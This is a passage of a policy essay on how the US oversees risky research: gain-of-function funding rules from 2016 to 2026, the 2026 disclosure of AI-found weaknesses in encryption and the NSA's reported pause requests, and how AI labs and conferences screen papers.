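NIH staff had to decide which projects the pause covered. In mid-2016 an ad hoc group of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes members quietly discussing whether the project needed stricter scrutiny and then letting it through without a deeper check. U.S. Right to Know presents the emails as proof of weak oversight. They are decent evidence that the vetting was informal, but they don't show that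 the experiments were connected to the COVID-19 pandemic. Still, suspicion that American money had paid for dangerous work in Wuhan helped drive the later rule changes.

### Three projects in five years

The 2017 framework that replaced the pause applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill. It counted as enhanced if scientists had made it more transmissible or more virulent. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt.

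An HHS agency that wanted to fund such work first had to send the proposal to a committee of department officials. The committee could recommend funding it, funding it with changes to the experiments or extra safeguards, or rejecting it. The agency made the final decision and wrote any conditions into the grant, so a researcher who broke them could lose the money.

By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. Two came from Kawaoka and Fouchier, who wanted to continue their bird flu work, and HHS approved both.

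The low number could mean that very few experiments are this dangerous, or that the officials who chose which proposals to refer read the definition narrowly. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that HHS standardise the terms used to identify proposals for such experiments and tell the public more about who reviewed them and how. HHS had done neither by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

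The pandemic also exposed a flaw in the definition. The COVID-19 virus kills only a small share of the people it infects, but it is so contagious that it killed millions. An official could have decided that a similar virus was not virulent enough to need review. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that the NSABB's draft recommendations would extend review beyond pathogens with high fatality rates. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had wanted tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, said the draft made important advances but left a lot unaddressed.

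### A policy that lasted a day

In May 2024 the White House combined the earlier policies into one system with two tiers. The first tier covered dual-use research on a much longer list of agents, and nine effects of concern instead of seven. As before, the scientist flagged the work, a university committee assessed it and the funding agency approved a plan. The second tier covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to create or enhance a pandemic pathogen, which also needed review by the department that would fund them. A scientist or university that broke the rules of either tier could lose current funding and the chance to receive more.

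Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before. COGR, an association of research universities, complained of "substantial new burdens". Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

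Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such research.

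The order's definition used almost the same seven effects as the 2012 policy but dropped the list of agents. It applied to any infectious agent or toxin if the research "could result in significant societal consequences", so its scope depended on how officials read that phrase. Some researchers welcomed the order's aim, but several experts told *Science* that the wording was vague enough to stop low-risk studies with large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

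On 18 June the NIH issued a second *Implementation Update* (2025). The agency would end funding for work that met the definition if it was done in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding for such work everywhere else. Researchers had until 30 June to search their own projects for work that met the definition, and the agency would not consider exceptions.

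### The tuberculosis grants

The NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for research on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. In a letter to the White House, Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Twelve of the tuberculosis projects were on the list because they might make the bacterium resistant to drugs or harder to detect. Most of the suspended projects used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system. Taken literally, the order could cover such work, since testing whether a mutation causes resistance may well require putting it into a bacterium that lacks it. But tuberculosis is treatable, and drug-resistant strains are already widespread.

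According to Treatment Action Group, *The Washington Post* found that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. In a social media post, which OncoDaily reprinted in *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had been told to list every project that might meet the definition. Instead, it said, they "inappropriately" decided for themselves which projects did and shortened the list. Memoli then ordered them to submit the full list.

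The two accounts mostly agree on what happened but disagree about whether the staff should have used their judgement. The NIH's position would be reasonable for a brief pause while experts looked more closely, but the new policy, due in early September 2025, did not come until July 2026. Even then, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects on hold until the agency had its own rules for applying it. A tuberculosis researcher who lost funding in the summer of 2025 therefore waited more than a year, even if the project was harmless.

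In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, arguing that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostics and leaving the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025).

### The ban of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) approved its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. Under the earlier policies, a reviewer could approve almost any experiment if the benefits and safeguards were good enough. The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research altogether. NIH's *Announcement* (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

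The ban covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven effects and could seriously harm society. It also covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Work that has only the potential to produce one of these results is allowed after review. The policy counts a result as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

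A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The scientist states in writing whether the work meets either definition, and a university official certifies the application.
2. If it might, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering paying for the work, they also write a full assessment and a plan to keep it out of the banned category.
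3. A single federal review board studies the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. Urgent cases, such as a declared public health emergency, should take no more than 30.
4. The funding agency decides. If it pays for the work, the plan becomes a condition of the grant, and the university committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following it.
5. If the work turns out to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

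A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life science money for up to five years. The same penalty can apply even for failing to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly come under the rules. Grants must also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue a university for fraud if its certification is false. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say that the rules don't apply to them.

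The board partly addresses Osterholm and Ehrlich's 2012 complaint that an agency should not judge research it wants to fund. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The policy calls it an "independent third-party review body", but the funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and an agency may reject its advice. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a Senate committee approved in September 2025, would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board. GAO describes this as an independent body that would have to approve federal funding for high-risk research.

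The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review board and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. The suspension of the 2025 projects ends only when both are in place. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees.

### What happens to the paper

Grant review can also cover how results are published, so scientists and officials may agree on limits to a paper years before anyone writes it. The plans that funding agencies approved under the 2012 and 2014 policies covered how researchers would communicate their results. The 2017 framework made responsible communication a criterion for funding. Under the 2026 policy, a plan can restrict the sharing of information, and can require the scientist to notify journal publishers before submitting a manuscript. The scientist and the university committee draft these terms, the federal board reviews them, and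 the agency writes them into the grant.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by HHS's preparedness office (ASPR), says the policy is "not intended to impede" scientists' ability to publish. A requirement to notify a journal probably wouldn't impede publication, but a condition that let an agency withhold unclassified results would be hard to reconcile with NSDD-189. Such a condition could also make the research lose its exemption from export licensing, since the new policy doesn't change the export rules.

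Journals remain free to decide what to publish. The policy suggests that they consider adopting a procedure and stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. If a journal asks authors to declare such work in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions and any limits the grant places on sharing information. An editor who receives such a letter will know much more than the editors of *Science* and *Nature* did in 2011. But the policy gives no standard for refusing a paper, and it doesn't set up the system that the NSABB urged the government to build in 2012 for sharing withheld details with vetted readers.

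Universities must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. The policy doesn't explain how a university should recognise such information when nobody has classified it.

Purely computational research is mostly exempt from the policy, even if it produces the design of a new pathogen. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the organism in a laboratory. A scientist could therefore publish a dangerous design without review under the policy, though the White House plans to convene a group to monitor such work and advances in AI.

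### Too loose or too vague

Critics who find the rules too loose have long pointed out that they depend heavily on scientists identifying their own work as dangerous. A scientist who does so faces extra paperwork and may lose the grant, which creates a strong incentive to conclude that the rules don't apply. The new audits and penalties should weaken that incentive, but they may also make honest scientists avoid research close to what the rules cover, particularly since mistakes can be punished as well as lies.

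The other main complaint is that the rules depend on federal funding. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters of the 2024 policy called it the "clearest set of rules in the world" in a *New York Times* article, but wanted Congress to extend its rules on pandemic pathogens to all such research, whoever paid for it. The 2026 policy goes only a little further. A university with federal life science funding must report its privately funded gain-of-function work once a year, but a company that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow the rules. The policy states that banning such work everywhere would need a new law.

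Other critics say the 2026 definitions could cover much of microbiology. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Allen Segal of the ASM argued that the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat illness, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

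Lipsitch, who has spent years asking for stricter rules, also found this policy hard to interpret. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that it might turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording is indeed unclear. It allows potentially dangerous research after review, but also says that the plan scientists must submit for that review is not a plan for allowing such research. A footnote says that the benefits of developing medical treatments should be weighed against the harm, but doesn't explain whether those benefits can exempt an experiment that would otherwise be banned.

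In Senate testimony, Carrie Wolinetz (2024) defended the older system's frequent changes, arguing that policy seldom moves as fast as science and that American oversight had been evolving as new threats emerged. This is a fair account of the changes up to 2024. It is harder to apply to 2025, when the government replaced a policy as it was about to take effect, after universities had prepared for it.

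Some of the disagreement is about facts, including what the research has achieved. GAO found that the research had taught scientists more about how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The published evidence is thin. Of the 11 relevant publications GAO found in the scientific literature from 2019 to 2024, seven were commentaries and only two were research articles.

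There is broad agreement that an accident or deliberate release could be disastrous, but much less agreement about how likely one is or how well the safeguards work. HHS could help by publishing more from its reviews. It tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens and what it has done to reduce the risks, but it doesn't share this more widely. Some HHS officials told GAO that they would support releasing general information.

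The 2017 committee reviewed only three projects in about five years, and the tuberculosis grants were suspended. These are the best evidence that the rules were first too loose and then became too broad. Both problems arose largely because officials had to interpret a general phrase and were not required to publish their reasons, which a longer definition would not have fixed.

Nobody in the government has a full picture of the dangerous pathogen research done without federal funding. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single agency assess the combined risk from the country's high-containment laboratories, including private ones that work with potential pandemic pathogens. As of December 2025, the government had not put an agency in charge of this assessment.

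## AI-found attacks on encryption and the NSA in 2026

Grant conditions do little to constrain AI companies, which mostly fund their own research. By autumn 2026, some of these companies had models that could find flaws in encryption, and they had to decide whom to tell before the public. Anthropic sent one set of results to outside cryptographers and the US government and published it two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported more serious findings to the government, but neither has said publicly which ciphers those findings affect.

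### The lattice papers

A large quantum computer could break RSA, so NIST has chosen post-quantum replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is very hard with only an awkward description of the grid, and the security of both schemes depends on problems like this.

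Both standards use structured lattices, which follow an algebraic pattern. The pattern allows shorter keys than unstructured lattices need, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

On 16 November, Anthropic sent draft papers on lattices to independent cryptographers and the US government. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased versions of the company's Claude models had produced the research. The main result was a way for a quantum computer to attack certain structured lattices.

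Several of the cryptographers belonged to a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 listed members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research. Others work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France, and all serve in a personal capacity. They offer to review advances in codebreaking and advise on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and plan for more resilient systems.

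The group published its findings in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's papers. The statement doesn't list the questions Anthropic asked or mention any power to delay or cut the papers. The reviewers mainly assessed how much damage the attack could do, and concluded that for now it could do none. They also noted that Anthropic had found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice cipher, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

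### Why the attack is impractical

An attacker would need a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and even with one the attack would take far too long. The reviewers calculated that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks on the same standards need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

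The result matters because of how the number of steps in the attack grows with the size of the lattice. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size *n*, the number of steps is roughly *n* raised to a power proportional to log *n*. If that power were exactly log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while an attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The new attack would therefore eventually become faster than a 2ⁿ attack as *n* grows. However, the simple formula leaves out large factors, which is why the real number of steps at *n* = 256 is already above 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

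The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards also keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by using more blocks, which steeply increases the computation the attack needs. Increasing *n* instead would help the attacker most.

CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but didn't know whether the improvements would make real systems any easier to break. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the ciphers now in use. It also suggested choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining ciphers that rely on different mathematics.

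Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, was gloomier about the long run. In Aaronson (2026), *Now It Can Be Told*, he wrote that if the result was correct, nobody could still think the structured problems were hard for quantum computers. He recalled that when NIST chose its standards, he had asked why it didn't accept longer keys in return for a safer problem. But he agreed that the attack posed no imminent danger.

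### How the secret got out

The papers stayed confidential for two weeks, but rumours about them spread. On Saturday 28 November *The Guardian* reported that AI companies were holding back findings that might upend the security of the whole internet. The announcement of the review group then led to more speculation, much as the shortage of fission papers had alerted Soviet physicists during the Second World War.

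Charles Hoskinson, who already knew about the main paper, posted a cryptographic hash of its title on X. A hash is a short string computed from a text. It is hard to work out the text from the hash, but anyone who has the text can check that it produces the same hash. Hoskinson could therefore keep the title secret and prove later that he had known it.

The title of a mathematics paper is much easier to recover from a hash than a long random password is, because titles follow conventions and people already had a good idea of the subject. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The title began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices", from which any specialist could tell what kind of attack it was and that it needed a quantum computer. Aaronson posted the full title around midday on 30 November, hours before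 Anthropic released the papers.

Aaronson had already admitted that he had heard of something when commenters on his blog asked. Hundreds of people on social media attacked him for it, and one demanded that his university fire him. He replied that he had only refused to lie. Since the result threatened nobody in the near future, Aaronson didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours started.

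This criticism was fair, because there was no practical attack to keep secret. The delay did give the reviewers, who also used AI models, time to estimate the computing resources the attack would need. Without that estimate, many readers would have learned that an AI had found an attack on the new standards but been unable to tell how serious it was. However, the reviewers could probably have published a preliminary estimate several days earlier.

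Publishing the lattice papers did not end the confusion either, because some of the rumours concerned different findings.

### Weaknesses in ciphers already in use

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, had promptly reported them to the government, and had since consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't say whether officials could veto a disclosure.

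In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traced the talks to the summer. By his account, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei named no sources for this.

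His account is compatible with the joint statement. A weakness in a cipher can make an attack much easier but still impractical. Cryptographers may call such a cipher "broken" even though its users' messages are safe for now.

The public first heard of the discoveries from the government. On 2 December, the NSA told the owners and operators of national security systems, the most sensitive classified and military networks, to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies issued a joint statement on how serious the threat was. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, calling such a warning "quite rare".

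The companies' statement three days later filled in some of what the government had left out.

| | Government, 2 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the discoveries | Unnamed AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Some cryptographic systems now in use | The mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Danger | No "immediate and widespread threat" | No "immediate threat to the public" |
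| Post-quantum standards | Organisations should adopt them quickly | The weaknesses do not affect them |
| Link to the lattice papers | Not stated | None |
| Ciphers affected | Not named | Not named |
| Methods | Not described | Withheld |
| Dates of discovery | Not given | Exact dates withheld |

The government and the companies described the danger slightly differently. The government's wording is consistent with an immediate but narrow threat, such as one to a few valuable targets, while the companies ruled out any immediate threat to the public. Either side may have chosen its words loosely.

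On 2 December, even specialist reporters could not tell whether the government meant the lattice papers. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out that the NSA had referred to several companies and had not changed its advice on the lattice standards. Both details suggested that the government's findings were unrelated to the papers, and the joint statement later confirmed this.

Anthropic and OpenAI didn't explain why they were withholding their methods, but they probably wanted to give users time to replace the affected ciphers. They plan to finish moving their own systems to new ciphers in the first half of 2027. Other organisations have hardly started. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes Shachar Hirshberg of the security company Artemis, who said 95% of the certificates his company sees at its customers still use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum.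 Certificates are the digital credentials that let a browser check it has reached the right website. Some devices have their ciphers built into the hardware, so their owners will have to replace the whole device.

Secrecy about the methods also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Changing ciphers protects only messages sent afterwards.

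The companies' silence about dates is harder to explain. Exact dates would help a rival work out how quickly the models were improving, and would also show how long officials and companies had known about the weaknesses before warning anyone else.

### Guessing what was withheld

Officials had to tell organisations what to replace without saying what was weak. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) describes a seven-page advisory issued with the NSA's notice. Under the advisory, administrators were to list every algorithm they use and flag all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Elliptic-curve ciphers, a common alternative to RSA, use arithmetic on the points of a curve.

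Outsiders looked for clues in the advisory. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, collected their guesses in Soghoian (2026), *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the flagged algorithms that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense.

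The advisory is weak evidence for these guesses, though they may be right. As Matishak and Martin noted, none of the flagged methods was approved for national security systems in the first place, and the advisory didn't report that anyone had broken them. It even suggested larger versions of older ciphers, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The NSA would have had reason to flag the same curves in a routine clean-up.

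Some outsiders did receive the real information. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, wrote that the company had been briefed on "something" that was "a big deal". He said the briefing didn't concern the lattice papers. He told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, but said Cloudflare couldn't share the details. Officials had failed to arrange this kind of controlled access for the bird flu papers, but nobody has published a list of who was briefed this time or the rules for choosing them.

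Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret, and that anyone who spoke out risked losing access to further information. If so, the best-informed cryptographers could not correct other people's guesses. He worried that panic would lead organisations to change their systems too fast and cause failures.

A statement from NIST (2026) on 3 December did little to reduce the uncertainty. NIST said it had assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt those standards faster. Soghoian complained that the statement named no ciphers and appeared to discuss only the published lattice work. He thought NIST should speak for the government because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

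### The reported pauses

According to several news reports, the NSA asked the companies to stop looking for new results, which goes further than withholding those already found. The most detailed report is a Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which relied on two unnamed sources. They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google had slowed the work almost to a halt in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

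VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, though he wasn't sure that every company had agreed. *The New York Times* had earlier reported pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic at the NSA's request. These reports lend each other some support, but their unnamed sources may overlap.

The NSA, Anthropic and Google didn't respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement, which doesn't mention a pause. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed having asked companies to pause. The agency could truthfully say that it wasn't slowing AI in general and still have asked for a halt in one small field. The claim that it made a request is well reported but disputed, and no company has publicly confirmed it.

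Anthropic's publication of the lattice papers in November doesn't settle the matter either, because the research may have been finished before October, or a pause may have covered only work on ciphers already in wide use. Soghoian wrote that the NSA had "already shut down" the companies' research, a stronger claim than Reuters' account of a request.

Reuters' two sources also described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies:

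- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The other two proposals would change more. A first look would resemble the NSA's voluntary review of the 1980s if companies could refuse it or ignore the advice. It would be much stronger if they had to submit to it and follow the advice.

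Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these to be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, how it would impose them or which agency would enforce them, so their legal basis is unknown. The NSA needs no special law to make a request, but a compulsory rule would need legal authority. Export controls are one possibility, but the Commerce Department normally administers them, and they restrict sharing technology with foreigners more than the research itself. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters judged that a clearance requirement would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the export battles of the 1990s.

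Companies might comply with a request about cryptography even without a legal duty. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, a company that refused a request would have to consider how officials might treat its next model.

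A clearance rule would be particularly hard on foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. American AI companies employ experts from around the world and would have to seek exemptions or leave key research to Americans. Such a rule might also have excluded some of the people who checked the lattice papers.

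### Who should decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said it was a special case because the government has a strong interest in encryption. He thought officials were right to decide how such work should proceed and who should see the results at each stage.

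There is a good case for this view. A company that finds a weakness can't know how much military or intelligence traffic depends on the cipher, or which foreign governments might already be close to the same discovery. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Research that nobody has done can't be stolen, so a pause would reduce that risk more than secrecy would.

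But Altman's argument is about who should decide, and doesn't show that a pause is the right decision. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it reads foreign messages as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asked whether the agency had known about the weaknesses before the companies found them, and outsiders can't tell. The NSA's public warning urges people to abandon the affected ciphers, which is some evidence that it isn't trying to preserve the weaknesses for its own use.

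Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted part of the case for secrecy. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She thought researchers should handle discoveries about deployed systems carefully, especially when users need time to fix those systems. But she opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that people trust ciphers because experts have tried hard to break them, and that no country or small group of laboratories can contain a mathematical discovery.

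Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement. Although the companies had consulted the government about what to disclose, they wrote in the statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Reuters took this as a hint of tension behind the scenes.

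The lattice papers are the best recent support for Goldwasser's argument. Governments and companies are rushing to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and will depend on them for decades. Finding a flaw before a scheme is widely adopted, as happened with SIKE, is much better than finding it afterwards. CIRG asked AI companies to report which ciphers they had tried to break, how much effort they had spent and which attempts had failed. A general pause on cryptography research would cut off that information just as organisations are choosing their new ciphers.

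Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington policy institute, similarly argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He cited the Clipper chip and the random number generator that NIST withdrew in 2014. The government had promoted both designs, and outsiders exposed a weakness in each. These examples are good reasons to doubt the NSA's judgement about what the public should use. They are weaker evidence on whether it should see a dangerous attack before publication, since in neither case did the government ask researchers to delay publishing an attack.

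Soghoian's main objection was that restrictions would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The joint statement offers some support for this, since two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. But both companies are American and have some of the world's strongest models, and they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. Their findings don't show how soon a laboratory with weaker models or less computing power would catch up.

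One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If progress in codebreaking follows the same pattern, a long pause could use up most of the American lead. The withheld weaknesses might not stay secret much longer, because a Chinese laboratory could find them early in 2027, while Anthropic and OpenAI were still replacing the ciphers in their own systems.

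## What the precedents imply for screening AI research

The NSA's 2026 proposals concern one small part of AI research. No agency reads AI papers in general the way the NSA once read cryptography papers, and no national board advises on them the way the NSABB advised on bird flu papers. Companies decide which of their own papers to release, conferences check some papers for ethical problems, and the government mostly tests models rather than reviewing papers.

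### Who screens papers now

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers there often have to convince several members of staff that a paper is worth publishing, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer papers, which introduced the design behind most of today's language models.

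Sherwood News, summarising the same report, adds that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Security might justify delaying a paper on a rival's weakness until the rival has fixed it, but it can't justify hiding a model's poor test results.

Huang and Weinberg reported in *The Information* that Meta had also added another review for papers from its research laboratory, FAIR, and that some members saw this as a new limit on their freedom. Meta wanted FAIR to spend more time on products and less on sharing work that could help competitors. By June 2026, *The Information* (2026) described a general move by leading AI companies to publish less.

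Conference reviewers see only the papers that companies allow their researchers to submit. Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has let its ordinary reviewers refer papers to separate ethics reviewers, who consider privacy, bias and the treatment of human subjects as well as misuse. Many authors have already posted a preprint by then, so the ethics reviewers can affect a paper's standing but can rarely keep its contents private.

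### Models and papers

Releasing a model, which is a working system, is a separate decision from publishing a paper that describes a method or result. A company can offer a model as a service that it controls, or release the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run it. In 2019 OpenAI published a paper on its GPT-2 language model but withheld the weights of the larger versions. In November 2026 Anthropic published the lattice papers but withheld the models that had produced them.

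The United States made two arrangements in 2026, and both govern models and the companies that build them, not papers. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under it, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order builds on older voluntary agreements, which cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

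The other arrangement is an accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

A clause in the June order bars using the order to require a licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model. The clause does not mention research papers, so it neither restricts nor protects them.

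It is also hard to tell how voluntary the review of models is, because the government has not published the framework that sets out the details. In a letter dated 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Five weeks later, Conner called the review a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). VandeHei's report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models supports Conner's description.

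### The 2018 report and GPT-2

AI researchers were discussing prepublication review well before these arrangements. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a workshop held at Oxford in 2017. The 26 contributors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, suggested that researchers in a few sensitive areas, such as digital security, assess the risk of a result before deciding how much to publish. A team could release a vague description, an outline of the algorithm, or complete code with a trained model and a tutorial, and each step would lower the skill someone else needed to copy the work. An institution might also hold back a paper until safeguards were ready while preserving its authors' claim to priority, much as Gregory Breit had promised physicists in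 1940.

Brundage and colleagues offered these ideas as questions for study and wanted AI research to learn from other fields that had faced the same problem. They overstated how common such assessment was in biology when they called it the norm, since David Resnik's survey found that few life science journals had a written policy. Their fear that companies would cite misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy has held up better. They wanted anyone who restricted publication to explain the reasons publicly.

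OpenAI tried a version of this in February 2019. GPT-2 could write fairly convincing prose, and the company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released the model in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" comes from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to fix it before they tell the public.

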